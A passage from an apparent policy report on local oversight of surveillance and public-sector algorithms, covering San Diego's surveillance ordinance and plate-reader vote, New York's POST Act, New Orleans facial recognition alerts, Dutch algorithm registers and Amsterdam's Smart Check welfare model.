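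Some of that information probably did not exist yet. A department that must consult the board before it invites proposals cannot say much about how the eventual supplier will store and share data. San Diego dealt with this by voting twice. The council approved the technology 7–2 on 1 August (Sridhar, 2023, *San Diego City Council approves return of Smart Streetlights, license plate readers*), but the finished contract had to come back for a second vote (City of San Diego, 2023). The board could therefore comment on actual terms in November, and it objected that the contract did not prohibit vendors from sharing data. The council gave final approval on 14 November.

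The process took nearly eight months. The San Diego Police Foundation (2023) counts nine community meetings, four board meetings, two committee meetings and two council meetings. The police had asked for 500 cameras, and the council authorised all 500. The process put the board's objections on record and gave the council a second vote, but it is hard to identify any larger change it made before the purchase. Oakland's commission may have had a similar experience. In comments the City of Oakland published on a proposed camera contract in December 2025, one resident wrote that two privacy commissioners had resigned after the city ignored their warnings about the supplier, Flock Safety.

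Flock also ran San Diego's plate readers. The first review did not stop the city from using them, but the yearly review eventually led the council to vote to end the contract. The council had renewed its approval in 2025. In October 2026 a council committee voted to end the contract. It then emerged that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Two more council members withdrew their support, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), and the council president moved the annual review forward from December.

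On 16 November 2026, the San Diego city council voted 7–0 to stop using automated license plate readers. The city's contract, worth nearly $12 million, did not allow it to drop the readers and keep the streetlight cameras, so the council also voted 5–2 to withdraw its approval of the cameras (Balc 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). The council kept dozens of other police technologies.

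The ordinance was only one cause of the outcome. A backlash against Flock was spreading across the country, and the Los Angeles police had announced in July that they would stop working with the company, according to Balc (2026), in *San Diego could become largest city to shut off all ALPR cameras*. The ordinance provided a scheduled vote, so members who had changed their minds could act without first getting the subject onto the agenda. Leaving the contract also proved easier than its size suggests. By noon the next day, only two administrators winding the system down still had access, and the police said the hardware supplier would remove the cameras at no cost.

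But by then the city had held the contract for three years, and the vote could not undo the tracking. Refusing surveillance technology can also mean losing useful evidence. PANA notes that the first streetlight cameras helped the police investigate a fatal shooting and provided footage that later helped convict a sheriff's deputy of shooting a fleeing man.

### Staff time and the backlog

Most of the cost of these laws has come from technology that cities already owned. San Diego gave its departments one year to put all their existing technology through the same review. In June 2022 the city's budget analysts had a preliminary list of about 400 technologies, more than half of them belonging to the police. The list had duplicates and included tools such as Zoom and internet search engines, according to the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with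 Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022). The analysts expected the police and the city attorney to need one or two extra staff each, at $100,000 to $150,000 per position. The city had already budgeted $162,000 for a manager to oversee compliance.

These are small sums for a large city, and time was scarcer than money. When the mayor's staff counted again in July 2023, more than 300 technologies still needed review, StateScoop reports. To finish 300 in a year, departments would have had to submit 25 a month to a volunteer board that had spent about two months on the streetlight proposal. The ordinance requires only one submission a month, and at that rate the last technology would have reached the board after 25 years. In August 2023 the council extended the deadline to September 2026. By early 2024 the city had reviewed only a few of the 300, according to Times of San Diego.

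Seattle also began with hundreds of candidate technologies but cut its list to 29, excluding police body cameras and office technology. According to *Government Technology*, one impact report takes six to seven months. Seattle worked through the reports in groups, and the city's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* records that the council has approved the final drafts for every group. This suggests that a city can clear such a backlog if it keeps the list short. The register records no refusals among those groups, but it would not show ideas that departments dropped beforehand.

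San Diego's budget analysts had suggested combining the district meetings. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) reports that the police now typically hold one meeting in a central place and broadcast it to other sites, where an officer takes questions. This saves several evenings of staff time, but it is worse for residents who would have liked to question the people in charge.

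### The amendments of 2024

In February 2024, San Diego narrowed its surveillance ordinance. The amended text exempts security cameras that protect city buildings, databases that other agencies control, and city staff while they work for federal task forces. Until September 2026, it also let departments sign new contracts without review for technology they already used, which suggests the old wording had been delaying renewals.

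Officials wanted to give staff clearer directions and "continue necessary operations", according to a second Government Technology report. The mayor's recommendations were meant to fix unintended administrative problems, according to the ordinance. Marni von Wilpert, who chaired the council's Public Safety Committee, had similarly defended the 2023 changes, telling the council that revising the law showed it was paying attention (Cities Today).

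Seth Hall, of the coalition that helped write the ordinance, called the amendments "a wrecking ball". In *San Diego City Council Breaks TRUST*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Martinez (2024) accused the council of cutting many of the provisions that made police surveillance transparent. Another opponent, quoted by Times of San Diego, worried that the council was opening doors "that didn't need to be opened" when AI was advancing so quickly.

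Both sides had reasonable arguments. A public hearing about Zoom does little good, and the people who have to carry out a law that requires one will soon lose patience with it. But the exemption for federal task forces is unrelated to paperwork about search engines. It removes from review a whole kind of police work that residents who fear immigration enforcement would particularly want to know about. Seattle's shorter list suggests that San Diego could have fixed the backlog by narrowing its definition of surveillance technology, without exempting the task forces.

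### New York's notice without approval

New York City requires notice but not approval. Under its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, the police department must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to send comments to the police commissioner. The department can then go ahead regardless of the comments. Because the notice period is tied to use, not purchase, the department may already have signed a contract when the 90 days begin.

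The weaker rule was much quicker to carry out. The NYPD published its final policies for existing technologies on 11 April 2021, while San Diego was still debating its ordinance. But New York City's inspector general for the police found in 2022, and again in 2023, that the department was grouping different technologies under a single policy, which left the public knowing less about each. A later report from the same office found that the department's policies on drones did not fully or accurately describe how it flew them.

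Grouping also affects timing, because it lets the police treat a new device as one already in use. On 11 April 2023 the city unveiled four-legged robots and a launcher that fires GPS trackers, among other tools (City & State (2023)). Legal Aid Society's *NYPD POST Act Compliance Failures* (2023) complained that the police planned to start using the new technologies immediately, without the 90 days' notice. The department maintained that a technology similar to one already in use need not go through the process again, according to News 12's *NYPD pushed to be more transparent on surveillance technology* (2023).

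The inspector general recommended seven changes, including a separate policy for the robot dog. The department accepted five and rejected two that the Act did not explicitly require, according to testimony published by citymeetings.nyc (2025). One of the rejected changes would have required the department to identify, in each policy, the technology's possible impact on protected groups. In San Diego, a council member who wanted that information could have withheld a vote until the police supplied it.

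### New Orleans: alerts from a private network

The New Orleans police received live facial recognition alerts without buying any technology. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by a former police detective, runs a private network of more than 5,000 cameras across the city. According to Bolts, it bought and placed the cameras, kept the database of suspects, and had an informal arrangement with the police. From early 2023 until April 2025, more than 200 of the cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and sent instant alerts to officers' mobile devices. At least 34 arrests followed, according to Biometric Update.

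Police had used facial recognition for years while it was banned, and in 2022 the New Orleans council replaced the ban with rules (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)). The American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the rules permitted some facial recognition but not live recognition by an outside organisation. The police also had to file quarterly reports, which included none of the arrests. Project NOLA's founder says he was open about the technology from the start, but the council and most residents apparently learned of the alerts from a *Washington Post* investigation in May 2025, more than two years after they began.

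The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts a month earlier. She said she had discovered that some officers had downloaded an app that received them, and she was not sure it complied with the ordinance (ALT 92.3). She then asked the council to make live alerts legal. The council considered an ordinance to authorise them but postponed the discussion several times. It never voted, because the ordinance's sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 for further study.

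By this time the council was considering a system that was already in use. Kirkpatrick could cite the hunt that May for ten escaped prisoners, one of whom Project NOLA's cameras had helped to track. This was useful evidence that an impact report in 2022 could not have contained. But the police had gathered it by scanning people who had no say, which the law probably forbade. If the council refused now, it would also be taking away something officers had come to rely on.

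### AI that nobody has to buy

A rule that applied only to purchases would not have covered the New Orleans alerts. San Diego's ordinance also requires council approval before a department accepts donated surveillance technology or acquires any without payment, so it should cover a free trial. New York's rule depends on use, so it applies regardless of price. A carefully drafted law can therefore cover free AI, at least on paper.

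Skipping disclosure is harder in practice when a department buys technology, because a purchase passes through people who can stop it, whereas an officer can download an app without anyone's signature. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) advises departments to build the ordinance into their procurement process, where a contracts officer can ask for the council's approval before signing.

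San Diego's ordinance is also unclear about arrangements like the one with Project NOLA. A department must notify the board before it "formally or informally" puts new surveillance technology to use in collaboration with another organisation, and this seems to cover such an arrangement. But the ordinance also includes a promise not to interfere with anyone who gives the police information from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation. That promise protects a shopkeeper who hands over a video, though the operator of a private network could argue that it also protects 200 cameras sending alerts all day.

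Updates are the larger problem for AI. Suppose the supplier of approved street cameras adds a feature that lets officers search all the footage by typing a description, such as "man with a limp and a red jacket". The city has not bought or signed anything. The department must list the change in its next annual report, due on 1 February, so the public might not hear about an early January update for almost thirteen months. The police need the council's approval before they use the cameras in a way that the use policy did not describe. But the amended ordinance exempts software that the police use to analyse data from approved technology, which arguably includes a search tool. In New York, the NYPD would publish an addendum to its existing policy.

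Other AI would avoid disclosure because it comes as part of exempt software. San Diego exempts office software and case management systems, which was sensible for the versions that existed when the council wrote the list. If a supplier later adds an assistant to a case management system that summarises people's files or suggests which to look at first, the exemption presumably still applies.

A city could regain the chance to decide on new functions by listing the permitted ones in its use policy and requiring suppliers to deliver any others switched off. Someone would then have to request the search feature, and the request could trigger disclosure as a purchase does now. The compliance guide already suggests that auditors check whether a supplier's settings match what the department agreed to, rather than the supplier's defaults. The list and the switched-off default would not help when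 an update makes an existing function more powerful, for example if a plate reader starts to recognise a car's driver as reliably as its number.

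## Algorithm registers in Helsinki, Amsterdam and the Netherlands

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government body uses, with a description of each. In San Diego, the public hears about surveillance technology because a department wants to buy it. A register doesn't depend on a purchase, so it can include software that officials wrote themselves, received free or have used for years, though nobody votes on the entries.

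### The two city registers

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their registers together in September 2020. They were thought to be the first in the world (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*). Each entry gives an overview of the system and explains what data it uses, how it processes that data, how the city avoids excluding people, what the risks are and whether a human oversees the results. Readers could send feedback or take part in research meant to influence later systems.

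Helsinki's first entries included chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking, and a system for managing the library's stock. Amsterdam began with software that checks parked cars, sorts residents' complaints about public spaces, and ranks reports of illegal holiday rentals for investigation. Only the rental system was likely to worry many people, since it could lead to an inspector visiting someone's home.

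Amsterdam deliberately published its register unfinished. In *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* (Wray, 2022), Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the city, explained that the city wanted academics and campaign groups to point out what was missing while the design could still change. He described a "mutual stranglehold" in which officials fear criticism and share only finished work, and researchers then complain that it leaves no room for criticism. This is a good argument for early disclosure, but Amsterdam applied it more to the register than to the algorithms, most of which were already in use.

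### "Unbearably light"

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on the Dutch government's use of technology, criticized the registers as "unbearably light" in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). Helsinki and Amsterdam had eight entries between them, all voluntary, and none covered policing or welfare. Yet the Dutch government had fallen that year over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

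They also showed that the Amsterdam register left out a lot. The parking entry covered the city's own scanning cars but not those of private companies. Another entry described cameras the city was testing to monitor crowds, but didn't mention that the police were trying out facial recognition in the same places. In 2021 two entries disappeared from the homepage without explanation, including one for a system that monitored whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic.

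Cath and Jansen's main objection was that a voluntary list of systems already in use lets a government build first and "ask for forgiveness later". They argued that it also skips the question of whether a city should use AI for the task at all. They were answering the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers for making AI seem like an ordinary public utility. Floridi thought officials would behave better simply because someone might be watching. Cath and Jansen replied that usually only a few overworked experts, campaigners and journalists do the watching. Dutch campaigners had defeated a secretive welfare fraud system in court before either register existed.

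The cities gave different answers. Helsinki's chief digital officer told Wray that the city had few AI systems to list, and that EU privacy law strictly limits sensitive uses. Schmidt admitted that Amsterdam had many "hidden algorithms" it still had to find, and said that describing them took a lot of staff time. The city's auditors later found that Amsterdam did not have a good picture of which algorithms it used and had properly examined only one for fairness, according to Gemeente.nu (2024), a news site for local officials. When a system is missing from a register, readers therefore cannot tell whether officials are hiding it or have lost track of it.

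Amsterdam did come to list less harmless systems. By December 2022 its list included programmes on serious crime and poverty risk. By September 2025, the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* list had 61 entries, including an application form that can award a benefit automatically and dashboards on demonstrations and on orders banning people from an area. The complaint that Amsterdam left out contested systems is now much weaker, but the complaint about timing still largely holds.

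### The national register and its rules

The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, after parliament called for one. It began with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. Amsterdam published in both its own register and the national one for a while, then merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, which reduced the city's costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that 513 organisations had joined by 5 June 2026 and that the register held 1,450 entries.

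The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) publishes the standard for entries, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024). It has fields for an algorithm's purpose, the alternatives considered, human involvement, risks, data, supplier and an address for questions. Every entry must have one of three statuses: in development, in use, or out of use. An organisation that is still developing an algorithm it already uses must choose "in use". Pilots have no separate status.

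Every entry also belongs to one of three categories:

- **High-risk AI systems**, as the EU's AI Act defines them. The register had 41 in June 2026.
- **Impactful algorithms**, which affect people or businesses in other ways. There were 653.
- **Other algorithms**, which organisations list for reasons such as public debate. There were 757. The health ministry, Ministerie van VWS, put a model that judges which documents are relevant to freedom of information requests in this group, to demystify it.

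The standard does not require organisations to list an algorithm before using it, though they may do so if they want to involve citizens during development. Listing retired algorithms is also optional. Some ministries have promised more, including the climate ministry (Ministerie van KGG), which said in 2025 that it would register new high-risk systems immediately. However, a system could count as new when the ministry signs the contract, starts a pilot or first uses it for everyone.

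Dutch law does not require publication in the register. In September 2025 the responsible state secretary told parliament that a legal duty was not yet appropriate (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's audit service to test how complete and accurate the entries were. Andries Kok of the association of Dutch municipalities had also opposed a duty, telling Gemeente.nu that lawmakers should first decide its purpose and whether municipalities could meet it.

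Voluntary registration has been slow. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that the register contained only 2% of impactful government algorithms. The number of entries has roughly doubled since then, but if the estimate was right, nearly all of these algorithms are still missing.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in late 2025, the government allowed organisations to withhold all or part of an entry on an algorithm that selects people for checks, because fraudsters might adapt to the algorithm. The organisation must be able to justify the exception. Workshop notes released by the province of South Holland (Provincie Zuid-Holland) also list fear of public opinion among the reasons for keeping an algorithm out of a register.

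### How many entries appear before use

The dashboard does not break entries down by status, so any estimate requires counting them. The table covers Amsterdam's full list and two small samples from the national register, each three pages of ten entries.

| Entries counted | In development | In use | Out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, September 2025 (all 61) | 5 (8%) | 45 (74%) | 11 (18%) |
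| National register, 2025 (30 of about 800 to 1,020) | 2 (7%) | 21 (70%) | 7 (23%) |
| National register, spring 2026 (30 of about 1,430) | 3 (10%) | 23 (77%) | 4 (13%) |

Roughly one entry in ten therefore describes an algorithm still in development, or about 140 of the 1,424 entries in the Algorithm Register in spring 2026. The true number could easily be half or double that, because the register's pages are far from random samples. Entries are sorted by the date of their last change, and organisations tend to update many on the same day. Nine of the ten entries on one spring page were Amsterdam's, including all four that were out of use. On a page from July 2025, all ten entries were in use.

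One of Amsterdam's five early entries, "Summarising legal objection opinions", describes a planned generative AI tool for the city lawyers who assess residents' objections to city decisions. It would summarise opinions on earlier objections so that the lawyers could work faster. Amsterdam listed the tool as in development after assessing its effects on data protection and working through the city's own ethics guide. A tenants' adviser who read the entry could have asked what happens when a summary omits the fact that made an old case different, or suggested that lawyers read the original opinion before relying on a summary. But the city had put the tool under "other algorithms", where someone looking for systems that affect people's rights might not look.

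Early entries vary a good deal in quality. One in the Algorithm Register, for PDF2GIS, which extracts building data from drawings, gives the exact test phase the tool had reached. Another, in the register in July 2025, describes a tool that removes personal data from documents before publication. Its owner classed the tool as high-risk but left the field for impact assessments blank. The assessment may not have been finished, but a reader who wanted to comment on the risks had little information about them.

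The statuses are also not fully reliable. Amsterdam lists a pilot of street sensors that recognise types of sound as "in use", but a pilot of sensors that count people as "in development". Its model of boat traffic on the canals is "in use", although according to its description it has been under development since 2022. Each label may be defensible under the standard, but a reader cannot tell from "in use" whether a system is on trial in one street or already covers the whole city.

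### Who reads the entries

*Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)*, a parliamentary exchange (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023), reports that in July 2023 the national register held 123 entries and had received just over 10,000 visitors since its launch, or about 400 a week. These figures leave out visits to Amsterdam's own register. They do not show how many visitors were ordinary residents, but there are signs that most were not. In the 2025 letter, the state secretary described the register as meant mainly for citizens but increasingly useful to governments, regulators and researchers.

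The best evidence on the register's readers is ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the interior ministry based on 43 interviews with 50 people. Eight interviews were with regulators, eight with academics and other specialists, and only four with citizens. The register's staff had also spent two days talking to people in libraries. More than half of the 50 interviewees thought the site worked well. Their most common complaint was about blank or badly completed fields. Many could not find the full list of algorithms without the interviewer's help. Some pointed out that people with a problem usually know which organisation caused it but not the algorithm's name, and asked for a search by postcode.

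Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a reader's response to a register entry changed a system before its first use. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because few entries appear that early and organisations rarely publish their reasons for changing a design. The known effects are on what organisations document and disclose. After the broadcaster NOS reported on incomplete entries in 2023, some organisations filled them in. Members of parliament asked whether the register should reveal that nationality affects visa applicants' risk scores, and the state secretary agreed that it should show what data an algorithm uses. Schmidt thought that building Amsterdam's register had helped to persuade colleagues to document their algorithms.

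All of these help people hold a government to account. A resident cannot challenge an algorithm she has never heard of, and an entry at least gives her its purpose and a contact. Cath and Jansen were right that a register is no substitute for deciding whether to build the system, but they probably undervalued registers for people whose cases an algorithm has already affected.

### Using a register for early influence

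A public list could give people influence, and the Dutch standard already has a status for this purpose. But an early entry does not tell readers how long they have to comment. Someone who finds the entry on legal summaries cannot tell whether she has a week or a year. The start date field is for the month in which an organisation began using the algorithm, so it is blank during development. There is also no field for the date on which the organisation will sign a contract or decide whether to go ahead.

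Adding an expected decision date would take little work. Requiring high-risk and impactful systems to appear in the register before that date would take more work, and the burden would fall more on the officials who write the entries than on readers. The rule need not overwhelm readers with notices. Those two categories held 694 entries in June 2026, after three and a half years, and most municipalities had fewer than ten entries of any kind. A local newspaper or tenants' group that received alerts only for its own municipality might get one or two a year.

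Early notice would also achieve less where municipalities buy the same product. Two entries in the Algorithm Register in spring 2026 had almost identical descriptions of software that checks residents' online requests for civil documents. The software was in use in one municipality and in development in the other. Residents of the second municipality could still argue against buying it or ask for more human checks, but they had little hope of getting the supplier to redesign it. They could, however, find out how it had worked in the first municipality, which residents can't do when a product is new.

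Feedback on a register entry also matters only if someone is willing to listen to it. Kok thought an entry could start a lively debate in a municipal council, but that a municipality sets limits on its algorithms when it designs them, not by publishing them afterwards. A city that wants advice at the design stage may do better to approach the people affected directly. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a tool for screening welfare applications, when it consulted claimants' representatives before testing.

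## Amsterdam's Smart Check, where claimants' representatives were consulted before testing

When someone applies for social assistance in Amsterdam, a caseworker first checks the application for irregularities. If something looks wrong, investigators may ask for the applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her money may arrive late. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

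In 2019 the city's welfare department began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would eventually take over the caseworker's first reading. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that they cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

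The department knew about the childcare benefits scandal, and Amsterdam had once used a crude scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. For Smart Check, the department chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a person's score. The finished version used 15 characteristics, including previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations which characteristics tended to go with errors. It then gave each new application a risk score and flagged any above 0.56.

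### Three meetings with the Participation Council

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on work and income policy but, unlike the elected city council, could not make decisions. Staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. They explained its purpose, the data, the bias analysis and how caseworkers' jobs would change, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

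In March 2022 the Participation Council formally advised the city to stop. Its main argument was that the system was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the model treated year of birth as a sign of risk, which the council considered discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

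By that figure, the city would analyse the personal data of 970 honest applicants in every 1,000 to find 30 dishonest ones. The argument has some force, but caseworkers were already reading all 1,000 applications. Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt too.

The city continued the project but changed the model. It reduced the number of variables and removed age, along with others that might introduce bias.

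### The first model and its correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, which the city later shared with reporters, appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

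The model did not use nationality as an input, so other characteristics must have carried some of the same information. Removing age, as the Participation Council wanted, therefore could not guarantee that the model would treat young and old applicants equally.

The analysts also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

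Whether the model looked biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row shows that non-Dutch applicants bore more of the wrongful investigations, but the third shows that a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that wrongful investigations would burden each group equally. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another.

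To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. The model then learned a weaker link between errors and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants, and it wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

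The correction did not help men, and it widened a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not checked for. Someone who had spent decades campaigning for women on welfare might well have asked about parents, but the Participation Council had stopped working with the project in March, two months before the first test on recent applications.

### Late notice and a live pilot

The city told other people about Smart Check much closer to the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023. He warned officials that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas. The elected city council heard about the plan in March, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials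 were informing the council, not asking it to vote.

Smart Check also went into the public algorithm register that spring. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. These claims remained after an update in September 2025, though the entry is now marked "out of use". The entry mentions neither the pilot's results nor the Participation Council's objection.

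Applicants learned of the algorithm from the application form and could refuse to let it process their data. The legal scholar Çapkurt (2025) notes in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, citing the city's own documents, that nobody refused. Applicants may not have minded, but a person who needs money for rent might also worry that refusing a fraud check would look suspicious, or might not read that part of the form. Çapkurt adds that it is unclear whether the city told applicants why the system had flagged them.

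The best-supported dates for the pilot are April to August 2023, which both openresearch.amsterdam and Çapkurt give. The register announced it for April to July, but that was a plan written before the pilot had finished. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, and the June date may mark a change in how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center account describes a start with a limited set of applications that a human also reviewed, whereas Lighthouse Reports describes the model screening every new application in place of caseworkers.

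The model flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications it scored, or about 26%, while caseworkers had normally flagged around 7%. Staff used a checklist to decide which flagged applications to send on, so the city did not fully investigate all 408. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold, which would have been easy to raise, was too low, probably because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants.

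The bias was harder to fix because it had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this may have been chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. In its evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems fair.

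Accounts also conflict on whether the model worked. The city concluded that the model chose applications for investigation more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the share that turned up a problem hardly improved. Once the model had replaced the caseworkers, the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications, so it is difficult to say which account is right.

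In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The elected council agreed in April 2024. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and thinks the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. With four times as many applications, the city could have learned much more about the gap between men and women, but it would have exposed several thousand more people to a model that might discriminate.

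The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The first figure is rough, because existing staff did most of the work. If the projected savings had been right, the system would have paid for itself in about three months, which helps explain why officials persisted after the Participation Council's advice.

### Consulting on the design and on whether to build

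The Participation Council advised on whether the city should use the algorithm at all, but the city treated the advice mainly as comments on the design. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that residents' participation played "a crucial role" in development. That is true of the choice of variables, but the project continued for another 20 months after the Participation Council asked for it to stop, and ended only after the pilot produced disappointing results.

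De Koning doubts that any version would have satisfied the members. He told reporters that the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system and feared another scandal. If he is right, their refusal is weak evidence about this particular model's quality. Even so, they had some good reasons to object, and these could be checked. The model did use year of birth, and the elected council had not yet discussed the project.

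A better argument against giving such a group a veto is that the city was also responsible for applicants whom caseworkers were wrongly investigating, and rejecting the algorithm did nothing for them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the project meant going back to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always said so. The city could have tackled the caseworkers' bias without an algorithm. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

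The city has since published *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* on openresearch.amsterdam for staff who involve residents in AI projects. The guidelines distinguish participation in design from participation in the decision, and tell staff to be clear from the start about what residents can influence. Officials could have followed that rule in 2021 by promising to put the Participation Council's advice before the elected council for a vote, or by saying that only the design was open for discussion. In the second case, the Participation Council's members might have stayed away, but they would have known what they were being asked.

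Residents seem to care about both the decision to use an algorithm and its design, and somewhat more about the decision. In a May 2023 city panel survey, described in openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, 64% of the 99 respondents wanted a say in whether the city uses an algorithm, 43% wanted a say in its design, and 90% wanted to be able to contest a decision made with one. The sample was small, and respondents had signed up for city surveys, so they were probably more interested in local government than most people, but 94% of them had never heard of the algorithm register.

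*Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports that participation in Amsterdam has often come late and served to consult residents or legitimise plans, without giving residents real influence. Smart Check is a partial exception, because the consultation came early enough to change the model. But the Participation Council could not find anyone willing to decide on its main objection. The city abolished the council in 2024.

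### What benefit recipients think of AI

A later study suggests that people outside the Participation Council share its distrust. *Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes three surveys that a team from the Toulouse School of Economics and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin ran with more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers asked participants to imagine applying for a benefit. A human administrator would take, for example, eight weeks to decide, while an AI system would decide sooner but carry a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim.

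The American sample was representative of the population, and about a fifth of its members were receiving benefits. For the British sample, the researchers recruited equal numbers of people who did and did not receive Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Some participants chose for themselves, and others predicted what the other group would choose. Some of the British participants could earn a bonus for predicting accurately.

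Many people would accept slightly more errors for a faster decision, but benefit recipients were significantly less willing to rely on AI than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when they could earn money for correct answers. Recipients were better at understanding non-recipients than the reverse. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was equally fast and accurate.

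The survey participants made hypothetical choices about a different kind of system. Smart Check did not decide claims, and it offered fewer investigations rather than shorter waits. None of the participants were from the Netherlands, either. But the surveys still give officials reason to distrust their own guesses about what claimants will accept, and not to rely on a survey of all residents, in which claimants will usually be a minority. If many recipients would still prefer a human to an equally accurate machine, removing variables and correcting bias will not win them over. De Koning may have been right that the Participation Council would never agree, but the surveys suggest many other claimants would have been just as hard to convince.

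### Whether 2021 was early

The affected people and their representatives heard about Smart Check at very different times:

| Who was told | When | Time left before the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Autumn 2021 | About 18 months |
| Elected city council | March 2023 | A few weeks |
| Readers of the register | Spring 2023 | A few weeks at most |
| Applicants | When they filled in the form | None |

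In 2021 the city could still have stopped the project with little disruption, because it was building the system itself, caseworkers were still doing the screening, and nothing else depended on the model. Even in November 2023 the alderman could end the project with an announcement, so lock-in was never the main obstacle. The Participation Council therefore heard about the project early, in the sense that the city could still easily stop it.

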